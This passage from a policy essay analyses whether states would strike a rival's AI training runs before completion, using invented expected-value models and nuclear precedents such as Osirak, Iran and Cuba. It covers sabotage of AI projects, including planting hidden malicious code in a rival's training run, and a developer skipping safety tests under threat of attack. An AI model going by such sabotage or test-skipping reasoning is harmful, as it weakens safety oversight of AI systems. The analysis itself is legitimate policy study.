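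| Assumption | Cost of a mistaken strike | Cost of a missed strike | Probability needed | Independent alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 20 | 40 | 33% | 2 |
| A late strike still averts 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 2 |
| A strike costs 50 | 50 | 10 | 83% | 3 |
| The danger is twice as large | 20 | 100 | 17% | 1 |

If a late strike would still help, missing the window does less harm, so the government can ask for more evidence before it acts. Arnold's account of the dilemma leaves out this possibility. He warns that a fearful government may treat a missed breakthrough as a threat to its existence and decide that retaliation would be less harmful than permanent domination by its rival. If that fear leads officials to assume the danger is twice as large, they will act on evidence they would otherwise have rejected, as the last row shows.

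### How a deadline distorts judgment

A deadline encourages such worst-case assumptions. Officials with months to decide can ask how likely a disaster is, but those with only days may ask whether anyone can rule it out, which nobody can do with a new technology. With the original numbers, a government that has had one alarm should wait for another even if the window will probably close first, because a strike would on average prevent about 18 units of harm and cause 20. If officials double the assumed danger without any new evidence about the rival, they should strike at once when the chance of missing the window is above about 23 percent.

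The pressure on analysts may make the evidence worse. An analyst who misses a decisive model could be blamed for a national catastrophe, while one who raises a false alarm may only waste some time, unless someone acts on it. Analysts are therefore tempted to report weaker signs. Suppose they begin to raise an alarm for 95 percent of dangerous runs instead of 80, but also for 50 percent of harmless ones instead of 20. The chance that an alarm points to a dangerous run then falls from 31 percent to 17, but leaders who don't know that the standard has slipped may still believe it is 31.

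Officials may also treat a rival's target date as a deadline. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise, run six times, in which players advised the president on a crisis over AGI. They first read intelligence reports that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Real projects often run late, but a government can easily base its own timetable on a date in an intelligence report. In the next turn, an American company asked for government support after passing a threshold that it claimed represented AGI. Real leaders may likewise have to rely on experts who stand to gain from alarm.

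A mistaken strike would be hard to recognise afterwards, because nobody would see what the model would have become. Leaders could claim that they had prevented a disaster, and analysts could keep using the same faulty indicators for the next run. If the government had waited and the model had turned out to be harmless, it would have learned that its indicators were too sensitive. Intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated nuclear programmes, but inspectors could sometimes examine the sites and correct the record. Inspectors would learn little about an unfinished model from the ruins of a data center, though captured checkpoints or documents might help.

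### What the United States should track

CNAS recommends that American policymakers develop "a technically sophisticated way" to track both the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for frontier systems. Tracking both makes sense because they have different weaknesses. Inputs such as chips and power are visible early but have many innocent uses. Test results are better evidence of the danger, but they come late and can be hard to interpret, as METR found with Sol. An alarm from each would therefore be closer to the independent pair in the calculation than two reports about the same building would be.

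IFP wants American agencies to collect information on China by watching regulators, lab executives, leading researchers, the labs' computer systems and chip companies, and to combine what they learn in one organisation. Analysts there, helped by private AI specialists, would warn leaders when Chinese AI posed an imminent risk. Informants and intercepted messages could provide some of the information that satellites can't, including how far a training run has progressed.

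Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study, also argues that Washington should start assessing what intelligence it would need to justify increasingly aggressive measures against Chinese AI, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. Leaders who had already agreed to require, say, two independent alarms would find it harder to lower the standard in the last week of a training run. But they might also feel bound to strike once they had the evidence, even if a better option had appeared by then.

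Better indicators would help least with a sudden discovery. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes's warning that China could make a "surprise technological breakthrough". If the breakthrough came from a new algorithm running on chips China already had, the inputs would look normal, and the first clear sign might be a test result from a model Chinese engineers had already finished and copied.

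## What does the exposed side do as its run nears the end?

The government whose data centers are open to attack can also tell how long its training run has left. At the start, it could be attacked at any time over the coming months, and it would probably lose the project if that happened. With a week to go, it may expect to finish before anyone acts, so the same threat gives it much less reason to stop.

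### Why exposure restrains a developer less over time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing the model is worth 100 to the developer and stopping under a deal is worth 30. Losing the project to a strike is worth −20, because the developer also loses buildings and chips. If p is the chance of finishing before a strike, carrying on is worth:

100p − 20(1 − p) = 120p − 20

This is more than 30 when p is above about 42 percent. If the chance of a strike is 2 percent a day, p = 0.98^n with n days left. The last column of the table shows the daily chance of a strike above which stopping is the better choice.

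| Days left | Chance of finishing at 2% a day | Daily chance of a strike needed to make stopping better |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 16% | 1.0% |
| 60 | 30% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 55% | 2.9% |
| 15 | 74% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 16% |
| 1 | 98% | 58% |

A 2 percent daily risk is enough to stop this developer only when it has more than about 43 days left. It would stop with 60 days left, for example, but not with 30.

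A developer that expected this risk from the outset wouldn't start the run. But it might start if it thought the risk was only 0.5 percent a day, which would give it a 64 percent chance of finishing. If an explicit threat from its rival on day 60 of 90 then raised the risk to 2 percent a day, the developer would carry on, although the same threat on day 1 would have stopped it. Outsiders tend to get good evidence about a run late, so many threats would probably come late too.

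Keeping a recent checkpoint elsewhere weakens the restraint further, because a strike late in the run then causes only a short delay. Suppose that raises the value of the outcome after a strike from −20 to 40. Carrying on is then better than stopping, however likely a strike is. A developer that keeps all its checkpoints on site has the most to lose just before the end, but it can fix that in a few hours by sending a copy elsewhere.

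Stopping also becomes less reassuring to the rival. A developer that halts with ten days left still has a checkpoint from which it could finish in ten days. The rival might attack anyway, or insist that the developer delete the checkpoint, even though nobody can rule out other copies. A developer that expects this has little to gain by stopping.

### The RAND argument

The RAND paper *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised MAIM partly by comparing halting a project with losing it to sabotage. In the example, if stopping is also worth −20, the developer should carry on at any chance of success above zero.

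The threat also works only for a limited time. As Mazarr writes in his later essay, a side that can reach superintelligence before an attack will be able to prevent it, which gives that side a veto over the other's MAIM strategy. The other side therefore can't safely wait for clear evidence. Rehman and his co-authors expected each government to watch the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity and to misread much of what it saw. They warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

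This assumes that a finished model would protect its owner almost at once. A new model might need two months to find and repair weaknesses in the country's defences. A developer with 30 days of training left would then be exposed for 90 days, with only a 16 percent chance of avoiding an attack in that time. It would still have a reason to hold back, but a weaker one, because it would lose much less than the whole project in an attack that came after the weights had left the site.

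This argument is in some tension with Mazarr's own view that progress is gradual, because if he is right, neither side would often think it was days from defeat. He fears the hair-trigger would arise if governments adopted MAIM as a doctrine and started to believe in a sudden leap.

### How MAIM could still restrain a developer

The strongest defence of MAIM is that a rival shouldn't wait until the last month. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to disable a threatening project before it nears completion. The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter could take months or years. If the risk of a damaging attack were 2 percent a day, a developer that needed 180 days would have less than a 3 percent chance of finishing unharmed. If inspections gave the rival a better view of the project, the two sides could also agree on an earlier limit with a wider safety margin.

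The developer also loses less by stopping than by being struck if the threat covers only especially risky methods, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, because it can continue with slower, human-led research. If that research were worth 50 instead of 30, the developer would need a 58 percent chance of success before it took the risk. With a risk of 2 percent a day, it would hold back until about 26 days before the end of the run instead of 43.

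Protecting a run can also slow it. Suppose a developer with 30 days left moves its run to better-protected sites, which cuts the daily risk of a strike from 2 percent to 1 percent but halves the speed of training. The run now has 60 days left, and its chance of finishing is still 55 percent.

Some sabotage would survive copying. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or claim to have done so. Every copy of the weights could then contain the flaw, and the United States might not trust the model with military work. A developer that fears missiles wants to finish sooner, but fear of hidden code would give it a reason to test for longer.

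The defence is convincing when the dangerous work is slow and the rival discovers it early, but it doesn't help much with a project discovered in its last month. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that states could make such a regime more stable by improving both their view of each other's projects and their ability to sabotage them. Improving the view is probably safer, because a greater ability to sabotage would also give developers more reason to rush.

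### The incentive to hurry

If a developer has 30 days left, with the last 15 set aside for safety tests, and the risk of a strike is 2 percent a day, it has a 55 percent chance of finishing unharmed. Skipping the tests would cut the remaining time to 15 days and raise that chance to 74 percent.

Suppose the tests would cut the finished model's chance of causing a disaster from 10 percent to 2 percent, and that a disaster is worth −200. Without a threat of attack, the run is worth 94 with the tests and 70 without them, so the developer should test. Under threat of attack, those values fall to about 42 and 46, so the developer should skip the tests.

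The overall chance of a disaster is then about 7 percent, because the developer has a 74 percent chance of finishing and a 10 percent chance of disaster if it does. With no threat and full testing, it would be 2 percent. The threat makes a disaster more than three times as likely, even allowing for the chance that a strike stops the project. The rival might still accept this if it mainly feared domination, but a government that mainly feared losing control of AI would be worse off.

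These numbers describe a severe crisis, since a 2 percent daily chance of attack means a 45 percent chance within a month. At 0.2 percent a day, the developer would keep the tests, because the run would be worth 87 with them and 67 without. The exposed government also has to guess the daily chance, perhaps from a rival's military movements and public debates. Chinese officials could find a hint in the CNAS study of competition over AGI. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) summarises it as suggesting attacks to stop China from reaching AGI first. A nervous official might not dismiss the study, even though it isn't government policy.

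Hurrying also helps only if the rival doesn't notice. If a visible rush doubled the daily risk to 4 percent, a 15-day run would have a 54 percent chance of finishing, no better than a 30-day run at the original 2 percent. A developer therefore has a reason to save time in ways outsiders can't see. New chips and buildings are fairly easy to spot, but a foreign government may never learn that a company cancelled its last two weeks of tests.

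*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing means being willing to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. A threat of attack increases that willingness, because each day of delay then carries a risk even when no competitor is close. OpenAI slowed down over a safety concern with Astra, which would be much harder for a developer that expected a missile strike.

The developer might be able to keep its tests by copying the model early. It could send the weights to a second site as soon as training finished, or send a late checkpoint even earlier, and do the testing there. The second site would need enough chips, and thieves would have another copy to target. But the rival's best chance to destroy the model would end 15 days sooner, and a rival that expected early copying would have to move its own deadline forward.

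### Precautions that look like preparations for a dash

Other precautions can frighten a rival. Most have ordinary uses, so a government with limited intelligence about a project would struggle to tell whether the developer was being cautious or preparing to rush the run to completion.

Spreading work over several sites is a sensible precaution against fires and power cuts. It also means that an attacker must hit more targets, and that the developer can carry on after losing one. A company might spread its work only to guard against accidents, but if it did so in the last month of an important run, its rival would probably suspect that it was preparing for an attack.

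Wildeford and Delaney include concealment in one possible American strategy, in which the United States would deliberately make it hard for an enemy to judge the state of its AI development and decide where to strike. This might deter a rival that attacks only when confident. But a country with hidden sites can no longer reassure anyone by opening its visible ones to inspection, and a rival that finds one hidden data center may assume there are more.

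A developer needs strong computer security to keep criminals and foreign spies away from its weights, but the same security can block a rival's milder forms of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects can resist cyberattacks, deterrence will rest on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly worry that countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models.

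Delaney notes that someone who preferred MAIM to an American dash might want the United States not to aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. Foreign governments could then see more of its projects and would have less need to use missiles. But the United States couldn't leave a gap for China's government alone. Other states and perhaps criminals might get in too, so this seems a risky way to reassure rivals.

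Threatening retaliation doesn't require any change to the data centers. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation, and note that its 2018 nuclear policy review already allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The threat could deter a rival without hiding anything from it. But a state planning a dash would want the same protection, so the rival would learn little about the developer's intentions. The rival might also think the threat was a bluff. Delaney gives the example of China's long record of "final warnings" that came to little.

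A precaution is probably less alarming if the developer takes it long before any decisive run and applies it to all its work. Banks and hospitals back up their data every day, and nobody sees that as aggressive. A government that waits for a crisis to protect its AI sites will have trouble convincing anyone that the timing is a coincidence.

### Reciprocal fear when both sides have runs under way

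In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may think the burglar is about to shoot, and the burglar may think the householder thinks so. Either might then fire only because he fears being shot first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

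A small difference in the initial danger can decide whether this fear spreads. Suppose neither of two governments knows how nervous the other is. Each believes there is a 20 percent chance that the other will attack regardless, and a 15 percent chance that it will attack only if it puts its own risk of being attacked above 15 percent. Each also believes there is a 30 percent chance that the other's threshold is 30 percent, and a 35 percent chance that it is 40 percent, as in the earlier example of crisis stability.

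The initial danger of 20 percent is enough to make the most nervous kind of government attack, which raises the danger to 35 percent. That is enough to make the next kind attack, which raises it to 65 percent. By then even the calmest kind should attack. If the initial danger had been 10 percent, even the most nervous kind would not have attacked, and the danger would have stayed at 10 percent. Modest reassurance can therefore prevent a war if it comes at the start, but may do nothing if it comes later.

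The comparison with AI is imperfect, because shooting the burglar disarms him, whereas a country that has lost its data centers can still hit back. Striking first helps the attacker only if it can finish its own run before the other side retaliates, or has already protected its project from attack.

Early copying can therefore also look like preparation for an attack. Suppose country A has 10 days left in its training run, country B has 60, and A has just sent its latest checkpoint to a protected site with enough chips to continue the run. A may only be guarding against a strike. But the copy, like a missile shield, lets A attack B's project with less fear of losing its own. A knows that this gives B a reason to strike before A does.

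The vulnerability of B's own data centers may not restrain it much either. If B expects A to finish first and dominate it, B's unfinished model is worth little, so A's threat to destroy that model is a weak deterrent. Fear of a wider war would still restrain both governments, but the vulnerability of their data centers would deter them less than it did when the two projects were level and far from completion.

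Root's first game ends in mutual sabotage even without this cycle of fear. It is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, although both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons or pre-emptive strikes increases the instability. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as the misuse or spread of AI.

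Schelling's problem is more hopeful, because both sides would choose peace if each were confident that the other would. Reassurance can therefore work, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma each side would attack even if it were sure its rival wouldn't. Hardly anyone can say which game Washington and Beijing would think they were playing in the last weeks of a run. *Against racing to AGI* gives some reason for optimism. It argues that racing is in neither side's interest once each counts the risks to itself, and that each can influence whether the other races.

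### What agreed vulnerability can bind

An agreement to leave AI sites exposed works best for things that are large and slow to change. Inspectors can visit a declared data center to check for thick concrete or air defences, and satellite images can show new construction elsewhere. Burying data centers would take a long time, so other countries would probably have some warning.

Hendrycks and Khoja also want checks on where AI chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggested that states might agree to keep their compute in a few large places even after better methods made this unnecessary. Training would then stay easy to find and disrupt.

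An inspector can confirm that a building is unprotected, but can't confirm that nobody has copied a checkpoint from it. Limiting the site's outgoing network connections would help a little, though an engineer could still carry the weights out on a few storage drives. Under a complete ban on copies, a single fire could destroy months of work, so the developer would have a strong incentive to cheat.

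The comparison with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fails here. The treaty kept cities open to attack, and nobody could move or copy a city, so the threat stayed equally strong throughout a crisis. With AI, the threatened object is a training run, and its owner can move the most valuable part of it within hours while leaving every building as the agreement requires.

Even after a developer has copied its finished model's weights off the training site, it needs chips to run the model. An agreement that kept all large data centers exposed, instead of only those used for training, could therefore still restrain the developer, which would know that its rival could limit how many copies it ran. The threat would mean little, though, to a developer that needed only a few copies and had a small undeclared data center.

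The agreement also has to survive the last weeks of a run, when one side thinks it is about to win. Delaney argues that without good verification, each side would feel pressure to break the agreement first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed either party to leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. Based on the trend in training times, a frontier run in May 2026 would take about six months. With the same notice period, a state that gave notice on the first day of such a run could finish its model as its withdrawal took effect. It might not give notice at all, since it could copy the weights without touching the buildings.

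## Have governments struck to beat a deadline, and would they strike a nuclear power?

No government is known to have attacked another country's data centers to stop a training run. The closest precedents are decisions about whether to attack nuclear programs, where officials have also argued that they had to strike before a certain date or not at all. Some governments attacked, and others let the date pass.

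### Reactors that were about to start

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq had loaded its fuel. Explaining the timing the next day, the Israeli government said its sources expected the reactor to start operating at the beginning of July or September, after which an attack could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also faced an election on 30 June. His opponent, Shimon Peres, had privately urged him to call off the raid.

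Israel faced a real deadline because striking Iraq's reactor after it was fuelled would have killed many more civilians, though the reactor would have been just as easy to destroy. Once the reactor started, Iraq would still have had to irradiate uranium and extract plutonium from it to make a bomb, probably over several years, with inspectors visiting. In the strike-or-wait model, C, the cost of striking, was about to jump, while r, the share of the loss that a strike averts, stayed the same. With an AI model, C may hardly change on the last day of training, but r falls once the owner copies the weights.

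Israel's deadline was also easier to estimate. A foreign contractor was building Osirak, so people outside Iraq knew roughly when it would be ready.

The raid's longer-term effects are disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's nuclear work had lacked direction before the raid, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a determined, secret weapons programme. The raid also left Iraq with the enriched uranium fuel that France had delivered. In 1990, nine years after the raid, Iraq invaded Kuwait and then began a crash effort to make a bomb from this fuel and some Soviet fuel. The 1991 war cut that effort short.

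Israel bombed a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007 for much the same reason, since it was nearly ready to run. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to attack on that evidence. Israel, which had largely the same intelligence but more to fear from a Syrian bomb, went ahead.

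### China's first bomb

In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed whether to stop China from getting nuclear weapons. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). Military planners drew up options ranging from sabotage to air attack. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev on whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

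A 1964 State Department study argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. It concluded that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks, and that a strike would disable the facilities for a few years at best. On 15 September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

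They had not known how soon the test would come. An intelligence estimate in late August said the test site could be ready within two months, but the test would probably come after the end of the year because analysts doubted that China had enough fissile material. The analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. A government that tracks a rival's chips could make a similar mistake if the rival's progress came from a better algorithm.

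Johnson's advisers could let the deadline pass because they didn't think it was their last chance to keep the country safe. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and could expect to deter a China with a handful. 1964 is a fairly good precedent for someone who expects AI to advance gradually, but anyone who thinks superintelligence would cancel out nuclear deterrence will reject the comparison, because no later threat would restrain its owner.

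### Iran and the "zone of immunity"

In 2011 and 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity". Iran was moving part of its uranium enrichment into Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Barak thought that once Iran had enough centrifuges there, an Israeli attack could no longer stop the programme, even though Iran might still be some way from a bomb.

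The United States had heavier bombs, so it could wait longer than Israel and still strike effectively. American officials wanted to give sanctions and talks more time, and Israel had to decide whether it could rely on an ally to act later. The same could happen with AI. If a developer moved its training underground, a government with weaker weapons would lose the ability to destroy the site sooner than its stronger allies would, and it might want to attack while they still saw no hurry.

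Israel did not attack. In recordings that Israeli television aired in 2015, Barak said that he and Prime Minister Netanyahu had wanted to, but that the military chief told them in 2010 the forces weren't ready, and that two ministers balked the following year. Two of the most powerful people in the government were convinced of the deadline and still couldn't get the decision through their own cabinet. A government with a few weeks to stop a training run might have the same trouble.

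Barak's deadline approached far more slowly than one for AI would. Iran needed years to dig out Fordow and fill it with centrifuges, and inspectors could count the machines as they went in. A developer can copy a model's weights in an afternoon without anyone outside noticing.

### The June 2025 strikes and the missing uranium

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and American bombers hit Fordow and two other sites on 22 June. Netanyahu said Iran could have had a weapon within months, but American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran wasn't building one. President Trump had given Iran a 60-day deadline to reach a deal, and Israel attacked on the 61st day.

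Israel also had an unusually good opportunity, because the year before it had badly weakened Iran's air defences and Iran's Lebanese ally, Hezbollah. It is hard to say how much the decision owed to Iran's progress and how much to its temporary weakness. A government that fears a rival's project will be most tempted to strike when the rival is least able to hit back.

The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attack began. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. For months after the strikes, the agency's inspectors could not verify where the uranium was.

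Iran's enriched uranium is the closest nuclear parallel to model weights that survive a strike. The attackers damaged the large, fixed plants, but the uranium, the most valuable product, was small enough to move. Iran would still have needed centrifuges to enrich it further, much as a developer with surviving weights needs chips to run the model. In both cases, a strike on the equipment can reduce the danger even if the product survives.

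The parallel makes a strike on AI look less promising, though. Each kilogram of uranium is in one place, so an enemy who finds the whole stock can seize or bury it. A model's owner can easily make another copy, and finding one copy doesn't reveal where the others are. Iran would also still have had to turn the enriched uranium into metal and build a working weapon around it, whereas finished weights will run on suitable chips as they are.

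Even after the attack, estimates of how long a delay it had caused differed. A leaked early American assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later said it could be up to two years. A government deciding whether to strike a training run would have to guess the length of the delay in advance.

The strikes did not end the conflict. The United States and Israel began another bombardment of Iran at the end of February 2026. The Intercept (2026) reports that Iran launched the drone attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf three days later. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to highlight the centers' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. So a state will attack data centers in wartime, but Iran was retaliating, not trying to stop a training run before it finished.

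### Do states usually act when a window is closing?

Famous cases can mislead, because people remember the attacks and forget the times when no attack came. Richard Ned Lebow addressed this problem in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984). Some American strategists then feared a "window of vulnerability", a few years in which Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most of America's land-based ones. Lebow examined whether states had attacked during such windows in the past, and he doubted that a temporary military advantage is enough to make them start a war.

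In 1905 Russia was losing a war to Japan and facing a revolution, so Imperial Germany could have fought France with little fear of an attack from the east, but it stayed at peace. It went to war in 1914, when Russia was recovering and Germany's chances were worse. A theory based only on the military balance would have predicted the opposite. In Lebow's view, leaders' political needs and fears matter more than the size of the opportunity.

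Other scholars put much more weight on decline. Rendall and colleagues cite Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) for the claim that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. This could explain many major wars even if states rarely attack when a window is closing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states face 50 closing windows and start major wars in 5 of them, and that there are 8 major wars in all. Then 5 of the 8 wars began as a window was closing, but states let 90 percent of the windows pass. A government trying to predict whether a rival will strike needs to know how often closing windows lead to attack, which is harder to work out because it requires counting the cases where no attack came.

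In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the instances between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons, and tested statistically what set these pairs of states apart from others. States were more likely to attack or consider it if the two had fought each other violently before, if the government seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept substantial harm to themselves when they see a particular country's bomb as a serious threat.

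For the United States, China meets all three conditions. The two countries fought in Korea, China is an autocracy, and their interests diverge widely. But the same was true in 1964, when the United States considered an attack and decided against it. The study counts attacks that were considered as well as those carried out, so its findings partly reflect when officials start planning an attack.

Many of the attacks carried out in the period also took place in wars that had already begun. The Allies attacked heavy-water production in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. These governments were already suffering most of the harm that a war would bring. Attacks outside active fighting are rare, which is partly why the one on Osirak is famous.

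The most damaging mistake came after the period the study covers. In October 2002 President Bush argued that the United States couldn't wait for final proof of an Iraqi bomb, which might come in the form of a mushroom cloud. American forces invaded in March 2003. Investigators later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Bush's argument had the same structure and weakness as the closing-window argument for AI, since officials treated a lack of proof as a reason to hurry.

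### The Burdette and Demelash framework

Burdette and Demelash apply this kind of research to AGI. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask how it would affect international stability. They develop a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war, then consider three scenarios in which the pressure might lead to an attack.

Nuclear history gives some idea of how such variables might work for AI:

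- **How large a shift in power leaders expect.** Johnson's advisers expected a small one from China's bomb. A government that took superintelligence seriously would expect a far larger one, which raises the pressure.
- **How sure they are that it is coming.** The Syrian reactor divided two allies who both knew what the building was. With AI, even the developer is unsure what a run will produce, and this probably lowers the pressure until quite late.
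- **How much a strike would achieve.** Data centers are big and easy to find, but the weights can survive. The pressure is therefore higher before copying than after it.
- **What the target can do in return.** Iraq and Syria could do little to Israel. The United States and China could destroy each other's cities, which lowers the pressure enormously.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whom Burdette and Demelash cite, argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that when a state can see its rival arming, the threat of preventive war usually stops the rival, because arming would only bring on an attack. They say wars come from suspicion about what the state can't see, as in Iraq in 2003. If they are right, the main danger is a war over a training run that one side suspects but can't confirm is dangerous.

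Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely overall, but that a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is a problem for the closing-window argument, which is mostly about a laggard attacking to stop the leader. A state that already has AGI knows the system is possible and has seen what it can do, while a laggard has to act on a forecast.

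The American nuclear monopoly is the obvious test, and the United States did not strike. From 1945 to 1949 it could have attacked the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb, and a few officials favoured attacking, then and later. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the Secretary of the Navy publicly suggested starting a war for the sake of peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. By the end of 1954 President Eisenhower's national security policy had explicitly rejected preventive war. The United States also had less time than it thought. In the summer of 1949 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet test would most probably come in mid-1953, but it came in August 1949.

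There were good military reasons for this restraint. America's early arsenal was small, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. A state with AGI might expect to win quickly and with few losses, in which case 1949 would be a poor guide to whether it would strike.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives reasons to doubt that AGI would easily bring decisive victory. Modern militaries respond to each other in ways that limit what even a perfect intelligence could achieve, and AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory between great powers difficult. On this view, the first-mover advantages of AGI are smaller than people tend to assume. Leaders who agreed would have less reason to race, or to bomb a rival to keep it from finishing first.

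### Would a government attack a nuclear-armed state?

The targets in all the nuclear attacks so far had no nuclear weapons, but the two leading AI powers have them. Wildeford and Delaney think threats to sabotage a rival's AI may lack credibility for this reason. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination through AI to the risk of nuclear war. They would also be less confident that a strike would work than a government launching nuclear weapons would be, and an attack that may well fail is easier to deter.

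By a rough calculation, even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war can make a strike a bad idea. Suppose a state counts domination by a rival as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. If the rival's run is certain to be dangerous and a strike would avert 60 percent of the loss from domination, the strike is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 6 percentage points. If the run has only an even chance of being dangerous, the limit falls to 3 points. If the rival also has recent checkpoints elsewhere, so that the strike would avert only 10 percent of the loss, the limit is half a point.

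The developer has the same reason for restraint, since it would also lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If finishing the model is worth 100 to it, and carrying on adds 5 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, the expected loss is 50, not counting any buildings destroyed in an attack. The threat of an attack can therefore matter even if an attack is unlikely. But the two sides are competing in risk-taking, so the one that cares less about the risk, or bluffs better, may get its way.

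Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, and they note that an attack might not eliminate the rival's AI programme. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think states might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

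The Cuban missile crisis also had a deadline. On 16 October, the first day of discussions, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that any air strike on the Soviet missiles had to come before they were operational, because after that nobody could promise to destroy them all before some were launched. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, and he still had not ordered an attack by 27 October, when the CIA thought most of the medium-range missile sites were ready to fire. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

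So the crisis supports half of the claim. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the chance of war at between one in three and even, which is far above any limit in the calculation. American leaders accepted that risk over a shift in power, but they did so by imposing a blockade, which left Khrushchev time to back down, and they let the deadline for a strike pass. They were also lucky to have waited, because Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons that American officials didn't know about and might have used them against an invasion.

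The air strike considered during the Cuban missile crisis would have hit Cuba, whereas a strike on an American or Chinese data center would hit the homeland of a nuclear power. The closest historical case is from 1969, when, after deadly clashes on the Chinese-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb but had few means of delivering one. The Soviet Union never attacked, and the threat may have helped bring China to negotiations.

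States do attack nuclear powers in other circumstances. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit Russia's data centers years after Russia invaded, so it wasn't risking a war it could have avoided. Delaney writes that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish. Rendall and his co-authors note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

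This fits the record on nuclear programs, where many attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons. A deadline may not be enough to make one nuclear power start a war with another, but it may still lead them to target data centers once they are fighting.

### The case that the threats are credible

Hendrycks and Khoja think the sceptics underestimate how readily states prepare for such strikes. They argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little reason to spy on a rival's AI or develop attacks on data centers, since they do such work even when the stakes are low. They also say that many American security analysts already understand the strategic arguments about AI, and assume that Chinese analysts do too.

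They accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect that to change. Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

The comparison with American action against Iran shows only that a powerful state will attack a weaker one's nuclear programme. Unlike Iran, China can threaten American cities with nuclear weapons.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is probably a better precedent for MAIM. It is thought to have wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Neither government acknowledged it, and no war followed. Delaney also notes that cyberattacks between states are already normal.

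But the most believable forms of sabotage are also among the least useful against a deadline. Iran replaced its broken centrifuges and carried on. If a cyberattack delayed a developer's six-month run by two weeks, the attacker would need to take further steps, each bringing it closer to the strikes that Wildeford and Delaney find hard to believe.

### Delaney's estimates

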